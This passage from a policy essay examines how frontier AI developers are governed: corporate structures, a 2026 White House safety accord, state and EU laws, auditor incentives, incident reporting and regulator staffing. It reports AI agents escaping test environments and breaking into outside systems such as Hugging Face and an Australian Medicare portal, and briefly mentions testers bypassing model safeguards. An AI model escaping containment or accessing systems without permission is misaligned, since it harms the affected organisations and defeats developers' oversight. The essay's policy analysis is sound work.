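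Defenders can reply that an ordinary company would have none of these checks. Anthropic wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety while still letting investors profit, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an attempt to fit the company's governance to the unusual challenges of transformative AI. In its filing, the company also made a claim about character, calling its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

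The public benefit form also offers some protection. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Gadinis illustrated this with Musk's takeover of Twitter. Twitter's directors had a duty to shareholders to accept such a high offer, even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the public's interest as well. But the form only allows directors to put safety ahead of profit in a given case and doesn't require them to. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, said the test would come when the public benefit became costly.

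### Money without votes

According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google owned 13.4%, but neither can vote those shares on general matters. The OpenAI case suggests they could still influence the company. Microsoft had no seat on the board that dismissed Altman, but it helped reverse the decision because it could hire OpenAI's staff.

Anthropic's suppliers have a different kind of leverage. Several of them provide chips, computing capacity or financing under contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it misses a payment. The company has roughly $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing, and about $70.7 billion of that total falls due in the year from the end of September 2026. Zinner notes that none of this shows that a supplier has ever used its contract to pressure Anthropic.

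The listing also gave Anthropic more independence, at least for a while. The company expected to keep about $117 billion, enough to pay those bills at the same rate for some 20 months without any revenue. It could probably afford to delay a model for three months. But if the board wanted to stop building more capable models altogether, the company would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computers it had ordered on the assumption of rapid growth. The directors inherit those contracts, so the trust would have more influence if it could object before the company signed them.

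### Meta, SpaceX and Google DeepMind

Other leading developers rely more openly on whoever controls the company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's special shares let him outvote all other shareholders. Musk controls SpaceX, which includes his AI business. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where Google's two founders hold most of the votes. None of these companies has a separate body like Anthropic's trust to elect most of its directors.

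A founder with that much power can delay a profitable model or release a dangerous one without fearing investors. In that respect, such founders resemble the autocrats in Jones and Olken's study.

Investors have not obviously suffered from founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter for American technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed them by 2.4 points. This may be because founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control. These returns also measure only what shareholders gained, and a company can reward its shareholders well while putting other people at risk.

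Google DeepMind differs from the others because its chief executive answers to a parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet pays the staff and owns the computers, so it could probably replace the head of DeepMind more easily than OpenAI's nonprofit could replace Altman, although unhappy researchers could still leave for a competitor. OpenAI's directors had little control over the money or the staff, but they had a duty to the mission, whereas Alphabet has no special duty to put safety first.

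## Which incentives and information flows do AI laws and accords create?

A founder with enough votes can rewrite a company's own rules, but not the laws that apply to it. Outside rules could therefore restrain a developer such as Meta, where almost nobody inside can restrain Mark Zuckerberg. Their effect depends largely on who would find out about a violation and what consequences the company would face.

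The latest American attempt is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk's xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord followed disclosures by three of the companies that their models had broken out of test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

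### What the companies promised

The accord is about two pages long, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives nearly all of its text. Each company promised to set up four layers of controls and audits:

- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
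- **An internal team** makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator** independently assesses whether the controls work.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The board committee could improve on OpenAI's 2023 arrangement, because it would hear from safety staff and auditors as well as the chief executive. But its members are still directors, and the accord doesn't change who elects them. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg has enough votes to remove any director who becomes too independent.

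A less obvious weakness is that the auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", in the wording quoted by the Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*. Suppose a developer records everything its agents do but plans for staff to read only 1% of the records. If staff do read 1%, the auditor can truthfully report that the control is operating as intended, even if 1% is far too little. Someone also has to judge whether the planned controls are adequate.

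The accord had no deadlines at first. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed deadlines with the companies on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. By the end of January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and will "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

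These minimum standards could help with weak controls, but they are internal, so each company may be able to decide how demanding to make them. The companies must hire an auditor by a certain date, but Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the audit itself has no deadline. A developer could meet the hiring deadline on 31 December and release several models before anyone completes an audit.

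### What happens if a company breaks its promise?

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The accord's text does not require anyone to send the auditor's findings to the government or publish them. That weakens even the moral pressure, because customers and journalists can't criticise a company for ignoring a finding they never hear about.

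The promise may still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, which the accord lets companies keep private. But such investigations usually start after something has gone wrong. Duball also noted that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI.

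Supporters can reasonably say the accord was never meant to do everything. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and the signatories agreed to keep meeting to update their standards. They went from signing to dated commitments in just over two months, much faster than most legislation. The accord also calls for a combination of checks that some of the companies might not have adopted on their own.

However, several of the companies already had many of these safeguards. Deutscher (2026) observed in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that leading developers already had controls against cyberattacks by their models. OpenAI had a mechanism to keep its test agents off the internet, but the model that broke into Hugging Face got around it. An auditor might have found the weakness by testing that mechanism beforehand, but not by checking only that OpenAI had installed it.

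### Who chooses the auditor?

Under the accord, each company finds its own auditor and presumably pays for the work. Ten days before the accord, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its safety (Chen 2026, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). A voluntary outside check is better than none, but factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their own auditors, and those auditors reported far more honestly under the new rules.

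In the commentary *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) pointed out that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess its own work. The developer could also limit the audit to the controls that work, and readers might take the favourable report as approval of the whole system.

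Desai proposes that auditors disclose their business ties to the developer, state what they did not examine, and have their work independently reviewed. She runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she would gain from rules that favour established auditors. Her criticisms are still correct, and her proposals would be fairly cheap.

Disclosure alone doesn't change an auditor's main incentive, which is to keep the client. Suppose an auditing firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for another five years. It finds a serious fault and thinks that reporting it carries a 40% risk of losing the client. Reporting the fault then has an expected cost of $2 million. If there is a 5% chance that anyone will discover a concealed fault, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $40 million to make reporting the more profitable choice. If someone independently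 repeated enough tests to raise that chance to 20%, a penalty above $10 million would be enough. If the developer could not choose its auditor, the firm would not lose that client's business by writing a harsh report.

Copying Gujarat's arrangement for AI would not be easy. Many firms can measure smoke from a chimney, but few can test the most capable AI models, and some of those work for several developers. Random assignment might give a difficult audit to a firm that can't do it. A regulator could get much of the benefit by listing capable firms, assigning one to each developer, and fixing the contract for three years so that nobody can dismiss the auditor after a bad report. The developer would still pay, but into a common fund.

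Auditors also need a standard to audit against. Desai and Deutscher both mention AIUC, a startup that has published one for AI agents. An association of accountants now offers it together with a conventional security examination and retests the agents every quarter, which makes sense for systems that change so often. AIUC took advice from AI companies and more than 250 executives at large companies. These advisers know what is practical, but they also have an interest in a standard that is easy to pass.

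### What the laws add

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law aimed specifically at frontier developers. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. The law does not require an external audit, but developers must explain how they use outside assessors.

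*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53's first year, describes the idea behind the law. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and then checks their claims. Governments risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

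New York's version, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives companies less time to report incidents, allows larger fines for repeat violations, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act and show that it does some other way. Under the code, developers of the riskiest models generally need independent external evaluators, with exceptions, for example if a developer cannot find a qualified one.

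The US government has relied on cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provided for voluntary government reviews of AI models. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says that government should work with innovators and "not stifle them".

| Measure | Incentive | Information | Feedback | Personnel |
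|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Reputation, with no stated penalty | Safety staff and auditors report to a board committee | Companies promise to fix the problems they find | No stated qualifications for auditors or directors |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Developers publish frameworks and model reports | Incident reports to the state, usually within 15 days | Protection for safety staff who report dangers |
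| New York's RAISE Act (due January 2027) | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Much like California's | Incident reports within 72 hours | A new oversight office |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Developers report on their models to the EU's AI Office | Incident reports within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Qualified external evaluators, with exceptions |
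| US order of June 2026 (voluntary) | Good relations with the government | Officials can examine models that developers offer | Developers can fix what the reviews find | Government reviewers |

None of these measures does much about who runs a frontier developer. Bank regulators in many countries can reject a proposed director or chief executive as unfit, but no equivalent test applies to the person who decides whether to release an AI model. The measures are meant instead to change what that person has to disclose and the consequences of ignoring a danger.

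Incentives and information flows can also work against each other. A developer in California can face a fine for breaking its own published framework, which gives it a reason to promise as little as possible. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise of 500 hours of testing by outside experts. Ziosi treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make. The state could address this by specifying which questions a framework must answer with a number or a date.

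### Warnings that stopped at the executives

On the day the accord was signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (summarised in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Duball adds that the warnings concerned cybersecurity, and that company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing. The testing then went ahead without proper security checks.

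In this case the information had reached people with the power to act on it, so more testing or a more observant safety team would not obviously have helped. Someone who favours relying on better people could fairly conclude that OpenAI needed executives who take warnings seriously.

A board can't easily judge executives by one ignored warning that proved right. Suppose staff send executives 100 warnings a year, and five concern real dangers. Executives who picked 20 warnings at random to act on would set aside about four of the five dangers. Excellent executives might act on 20 and include all five. Both groups would set aside 80 warnings, some of which would look alarming in a newspaper. To tell good executives from bad ones, the board needs a record of every serious warning, what the executives decided, and why.

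The accord could help create a direct reporting line from safety staff to the board. If OpenAI's safety staff had reported to a board committee, the directors could have asked why the company was speeding up its tests. This would work only if the staff could send their own words. If an executive wrote the summary, the committee might read that the team had "raised and resolved" some concerns about security. The accord refers to reports from the teams operating the controls, but it does not forbid managers from editing them.

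OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but that power is of limited use here because the agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. To prevent such incidents, a committee needs to be told about risky experiments as well as finished products.

### What could a whistleblower have done?

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of the most serious incidents. If they have good reason to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, they can tell California's attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not punish them. They can also report violations of SB 53. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made the report every month, and share the reports with directors at least every quarter.

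That internal channel seems well suited to the OpenAI case because it takes a warning past the executives who set it aside, but it could still be too slow. If an employee used it in early April, the directors might not see the report until the end of June, when the tests could already be over. A rule that urgent reports must reach the board within a few days would fix this with little extra effort.

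The warnings may not have qualified for protection. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An engineer who thinks a test environment has a leak can't easily know whether it would lead to that much harm, so a cautious lawyer might advise keeping quiet. The law also leaves out many people who might notice a problem, such as an engineer who maintains the company's servers and has no safety duties. However, California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or legal violation.

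New York's act has no whistleblower protection of its own. The EU's general whistleblower rules now cover breaches of the AI Act, but an engineer in San Francisco may not be able to rely on them.

Legal protection would also do little about the other ways speaking up can hurt whistleblowers, who might lose friends at work or hold shares that would fall in value if the warning became public. In the example of the 100 overseers, the conscientious ones always reported, and protection would matter most to those who had only slightly more to lose by reporting than from the penalty for silence. So a company that hires conscientious people gets more warnings from the same law. Relying on that would be risky, because conscientious people who see executives ignore their warnings may leave, as some of OpenAI's safety researchers have.

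### Learning from the incidents of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic's own review, explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models had reached beyond their test environments.

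Several developers made similar mistakes in the same year. As with the airlines before the Dulles crash, a prompt warning from the first developer to find such a leak might have helped the others close their own. The order of the disclosures gives this idea some support. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed theirs first, Meta followed by early August, and Anthropic reported another case in September. Publicity about the first incidents may have led the companies to search their records, although they may also have been responding to pressure from journalists.

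The Australian case shows what can happen when nobody has to report a breach. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). For about three months, the portal's owners could not check what the agent had seen or look for the weakness it had used.

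California's new law might not have forced OpenAI to report sooner. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only a short list of incidents qualifies. Most involve injury, death or catastrophic harm. Another kind involves a model that deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Agents that break into a company to get information about a test do not clearly fit any of these categories, so a developer could argue that it had nothing to report. The EU's code looks broader, since it gives companies five days to report a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach.

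Even a prompt report might not have reached Australia, because California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services and Europe's go to the AI Office. Neither arrangement guarantees that the owner of the breached system will find out. Ziosi argues that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and has to decide how to sort it. California should probably also require developers to notify the victim directly, as many data breach laws already do.

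Near misses may be even more useful than breaches, because there are more of them and nobody has been hurt. If an agent tries to leave its test environment 30 times and fails, the developer learns which barriers it tried to get past. None of the laws in the table requires developers to report every such attempt. A neutral body could collect these reports without naming the company, as NASA does for pilots. The signatories might share them informally at their regular meetings, but companies will tell their rivals less than they would tell a body that keeps reports confidential.

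Lawsuits make it harder for companies to report incidents candidly, because a frank account of how an agent escaped could become evidence against the company that wrote it. An AI law could protect such reports while still allowing penalties for the conduct they describe, much as the American aviation regulator does.

Somebody also has to investigate the worst cases. The NTSB could do this after the Tempe crash without defending earlier decisions of its own about Uber. Senator Mark Warner has proposed an AI Safety Board, but Congress has not passed the bill. A board with powers like the NTSB's could have examined the break-ins at several developers together and published their common causes. For now, the public relies mainly on each developer's account of its own mistakes.

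### Are the penalties large enough?

OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A California fine of $1 million is less than a millionth of that. If releasing a model a month early earned a developer an extra $300 million, the fine could not deter the early release even if the state caught every violation. A European fine could, because the maximum for a developer with a worldwide turnover of $40 billion is $1.2 billion, and a 25% chance of paying that would cancel the gain.

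Besides the fine, a prosecution by California's attorney general would bring bad publicity and could worry customers. But small fines can do harm if executives come to treat them as a fee, as the parents in Haifa seem to have done. California would do better with much larger fines or a different kind of penalty, such as making the developer pause the activity until it complies.

Liability could cost far more than a fine. After the Hugging Face breach, a law firm and the legal group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco. Duball reports that they accuse the company of breaking California's computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply.

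Liability has a big advantage over detailed rules because nobody has to predict how an AI system will fail. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has reason to look for dangers no regulator has thought of. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said reducing the risks would take "robust legal liability", along with regulation and a change in the race between developers.

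Liability works badly for the largest harms, however. Suppose a developer worth $1.4 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the owners can lose no more than the company's value, so their own expected loss is only $1.4 billion. They would refuse to pay $5 billion for a safeguard that removed the risk, although it would prevent twice that much expected harm. Liability also requires victims to show who harmed them. Hugging Face could trace the break-in to OpenAI's agents, but the victims of an AI-designed virus might never learn which model helped to make it.

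Insurance could help with moderate risks, though no insurer could cover damage of $10 trillion. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has reason to inspect a developer's controls and charge careless companies more, which would make a remote danger a yearly cost for the company. AIUC, the startup behind the audit standard, arranges insurance for AI agents that pass its tests. But insurers need past losses to set a price, and there are few for the most capable models. Insurers will also know less about a developer's risks than the developer does. If they charge everyone the same, careful companies may decide not to buy, which is another case of adverse selection.

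### The reward for releasing first

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said after signing the accord that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". That is true of some safety work, since customers will avoid an agent that deletes their files, but it is hard to believe of the rest. Basu reported that on the day of the accord, OpenAI was launching products designed to make AI more independent, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares with a prospectus that warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could make safety decisions with confidence, which suggests he thought investors' expectations could interfere with those decisions.

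Suppose spending another three months on testing would cost each of two developers $1 billion in delayed sales. If only one waits, it also loses customers worth $3 billion to the other, so waiting alone costs $4 billion. A law that makes both wait reduces the cost of waiting to $1 billion each.

Now suppose the executives care enough about the public to give up $2 billion for the extra tests. They would wait under the law, but not on their own. Without the law, safety would depend on finding executives willing to give up twice as much. I find this the strongest argument for common rules because it does not assume that executives are bad. It also explains why Dario Amodei has called for all developers to slow down, even though he could slow Anthropic down himself.

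A voluntary agreement can achieve the same result if each company trusts the others to keep it. The accord makes that trust difficult because audit findings go only to each company's own board. Google cannot see whether xAI has fixed its problems, so it has reason to suspect that it will lose customers by being cautious. If every auditor published a short statement of which promises the company had kept, competitors could check on each other without revealing trade secrets.

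### The case against binding rules

The best argument against regulation is that AI changes faster than the law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the House AI task force's legislative proposals had been "rendered obsolete", partly by advances in the technology, before Congress acted on them. If Congress had passed them, companies might now be spending money to comply with rules that no longer addressed the main dangers. Ziosi agrees that this is a serious worry and gives it as one reason for California to begin by gathering evidence.

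Rigid rules can make safety worse. If a law names a particular test, developers will train their staff and perhaps their models to pass it, and a regulator may be slow to replace it when it stops measuring anything useful. Voluntary standards are easier to change, because the companies that signed an accord could agree within a month to test for a newly discovered danger.

The objection is much stronger against rules about particular technologies than against rules about reporting. A duty to tell the victim about a break-in within five days won't become obsolete when models improve, and neither will a duty to let an auditor speak to the board. Legislators could put duties like these into law and leave the choice of tests to a body that can revise them every few months. If that body did its job badly, it could cause all the problems that critics fear.

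The cost of audits matters most for small companies. Desai warned that if audits are too expensive, smaller developers will go without them, or might give up and leave the market to the largest companies. SB 53 reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which can afford an audit. But a smaller company could still build a dangerous model, especially as the cost of matching last year's best systems falls.

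One argument against American AI rules is that they would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. A long compulsory pause could do this, but requiring incident reports probably would not, since a report takes a few days to write and does not delay the next model. Security rules may even help American developers stay ahead, if they make it harder for foreign spies to steal a model. Foreign companies that want to sell in Europe or California also have to follow the rules there.

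The signatories have also weakened the case against turning the accord into law. They wrote that codifying its measures might make sense over time, and that they were committed to carrying them out whether or not anyone required it. If they meant this, a law requiring the same measures should add little for them beyond some paperwork and the risk of lawsuits, and would mostly affect companies that had not signed or that later changed their minds.

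One objection is that a legal duty invites companies to do only what the text requires, whereas a voluntary one may appeal to their pride. The law could crowd out that motive, but companies with investors to satisfy probably have less of it to lose than a small group of volunteers would. A better objection is that nobody yet knows whether the accord's four layers work, so it would be wise to see some audits before making the layers permanent. Congress could meet this objection by requiring the audits for three years and publishing the results, which would give it evidence for deciding whether to renew the law.

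## How far does AI regulation depend on who the regulators are?

Any audit requirement needs officials to enforce it, and those officials may be lazy, corrupt or underqualified. A second official can check the first, but then somebody has to check the second. In a satire about husbands who set guards over their wives, the Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. Plato had already dismissed the question in the *Republic*, where Socrates says that guardians must not get drunk and Glaucon agrees that it would be ridiculous for a guardian to need a guard.

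### How the chain of guards can end

The economist Leonid Hurwicz shared a Nobel prize for mechanism design, the study of rules that produce good results when people follow their own interests. In his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) distinguished the game lawmakers want people to play from the "true game", which also includes illegal moves. Economists sometimes call a Nash equilibrium self-enforcing because nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. Hurwicz disagreed because that definition considers only legal moves. An auditor who can't gain by writing a different honest report may still gain by writing a false one. Enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them. Hurwicz added that people who normally obey the law may see no advantage in doing so if everyone else is cheating.

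Sometimes no guard is necessary. Hurwicz's example is a car park where leaving by the wrong exit slashes a car's tyres. He also believed that there are "intervenors", people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have the power or standing to stop it in others. He thought they might be rare and that well-run societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them, which is again an argument for selection.

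The chain can end even without intervenors. If the police are corrupt and their supervisors hold elected office, voters, who want honest policing for their own protection, can dismiss the supervisors. Unelected officials can also have selfish reasons to act against corruption. Hurwicz described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Senior judicial officials arranged a sting that led to arrests, which advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame.

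Hurwicz also imagined three guards in a circle. Guard 1 looks after a treasure and checks on Guard 3, Guard 2 checks on Guard 1, and Guard 3 checks on Guard 2. Hurwicz said this would work if being watched makes people behave honestly, which leaves open when being watched has that effect.

Suppose the treasure is worth £90,000, and a guard who reports a colleague's wrongdoing gets a reward. To steal the treasure safely, Guard 1 must pay Guard 2 at least as much as the reward for reporting the theft, and pay Guard 3 as much for ignoring Guard 2's silence. If the reward is above £45,000, the two bribes cost more than the treasure, so theft doesn't pay even if all three guards are dishonest. With ten guards in the circle, the thief would have to bribe the other nine, so a reward just above £10,000 would be enough. This works only if the guards can't profit from false reports and whoever pays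 the rewards wants to hear true ones.

AI regulation already has something like a circle of oversight, in which auditors watch developers, regulators can watch auditors, and developers watch regulators. But developers will complain or sue when a regulator is too strict, and have no reason to object when it is too lenient. For lenient mistakes to be corrected, someone else needs standing to complain, such as a company whose systems an AI agent has broken into or an auditor whose warning the regulator ignored.

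### Can public bodies hire people who understand the models?

Good incentives won't help a regulator whose staff can't recognise a dangerous model. Three public bodies do much of the government work on frontier models in Britain, the European Union and the United States.

| Body | Staff | Terms for specialists | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About 200 | Civil service salary plus a technical allowance | Tests models with developers' cooperation |
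| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025 | Many on fixed-term contracts and EU pay scales | Can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | A very small team | Federal pay, mostly below $200,000 | Reviews models that developers offer |

The AI Security Institute employs about 200 people, according to a recruitment notice for its next director. More than 100 of them are technical staff. Its 2025 job advertisements offered technical staff about £65,000 to £145,000, and an allowance made up more than half of the total at the top grade. Frontier developers can pay several times as much. To widen its choice of candidates, the institute hires people of almost all nationalities for technical posts, whereas stricter civil service rules apply to other posts. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, also had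 to adapt. Its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the people the institute wanted as among the most heavily recruited in their fields.

The institute has used this talent to find serious weaknesses. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said its testers had found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined. But the safeguards had improved. Experts needed about ten minutes to get round one model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours for a model released six months later, so a tester who gave up after an hour would have judged the later model secure.

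CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has also shown what a few good specialists can do. In 2025 its researchers found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's other protections at first seemed to make the flaws useless, but the researchers combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the AI. About half the time, the attack could take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The researchers needed to understand both ordinary computer security and AI agents to find the attack, and no checklist could have given them that knowledge.

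But keeping such a team is hard. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of its parent agency took over temporarily, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House.

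The EU's AI Office has had full enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to show whether it can use them well. It can draw on a panel of up to 60 independent scientists, who can formally alert it to a dangerous model. The panel is a sensible way to use people who would not join the civil service, but the office's staff still have to judge whether an alert is right.

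### Does hiring from the industry lead to capture?

The people who understand frontier models best have mostly worked for the companies that build them. The UK's AI Security Institute says its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor. Critics of such appointments fear capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

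Suppose a tester from the industry finds 80% of a model's serious faults and an outsider finds 50%. The insider would have to keep quiet about more than three in eight of the faults they found before the outsider reported more, which would take a great deal of bias. Insiders may also share the industry's assumptions and so fail to look for some faults at all. Pairing the two testers would help with both problems. If they found faults independently, they would find 90% between them, and the insider would struggle to hide anything the outsider had seen.

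Research on other regulators suggests that where officials work next matters as well as where they worked before. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues found in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, had mostly been tougher enforcers if they later joined law firms, perhaps because difficult cases showed off their skill. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that the extra patents seemed to be of lower quality. An AI tester's position looks more like the patent examiner's, because the tester's most likely future employers are the few companies whose models they evaluate.

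Simple rules can reduce the conflicts of interest of regulators hired from AI companies without losing their expertise. A public body could bar new staff from working on their former employer's models for two years and make them wait before joining any company they had tested. It could also make them sell their shares, since a tester who owns $2 million of a developer's shares loses $100,000 if a damaging report cuts the price by 5%. Until recently, former employees of private AI companies often had no easy way to sell, but Anthropic's listing should make this rule more practical for its former staff. Each restriction also makes a badly paid job less attractive, so a body that imposed all of them might find nobody willing to take the job.

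### What Britain learned from vetting bankers

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, insurers since 2018 and most other financial firms since 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets, runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority, which tries to keep banks and insurers financially sound.

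The regime combines selection with sanctioning. A regulator must approve people before they take the most senior jobs, and can refuse anyone who is not "fit and proper", a test of honesty, competence and financial soundness. Employers from the past six years must disclose relevant misconduct in their references. This addresses adverse selection directly, because a bank can no longer get rid of a dishonest manager by leaving the misconduct out of a reference.

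Each senior manager also has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish that manager, but it has to show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped this before the regime began. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate criminal offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Firms must also certify each year that less senior staff who could do significant harm are still fit for their jobs.

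When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, the great majority of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since firms have good reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. Fines for senior managers have been rare, which could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that regulators seldom catch it. Banks came under the rules three years before many other firms, so researchers might get better evidence by comparing changes in misconduct between the two groups, though banks also faced other new rules at the time.

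In 2018 a computer migration at the bank TSB locked many customers out of their accounts. The regulator later fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that a supplier was ready. Because a named person was responsible for the job, the regulator could ask what he had known and what he had done about it.

The case of Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, is less reassuring. In 2018 the regulators fined him £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but he kept his job until 2021. In 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority decided to ban him from senior posts because he had approved a letter that misled it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. The regulator had relied on Barclays for information about Staley, so it could not reliably judge his character while he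 was in office.

The government has since decided that the regime costs too much, and in July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed halving the burden on firms. They would require approval for fewer posts, decide applications faster, and remove yearly certification from primary legislation so that regulators could replace it with something lighter. The plan would largely preserve assigned responsibility for top managers, which seems the right part to keep.

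### Should the heads of AI companies pass a fitness test?

Existing proposals for AI use parts of this approach. Gadinis's plan would also make particular senior officers responsible, but would let each company choose them. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain how much assurance senior managers need about the AI their firms use. That explanation would cover a bank that buys an AI model, but not the company that built it.

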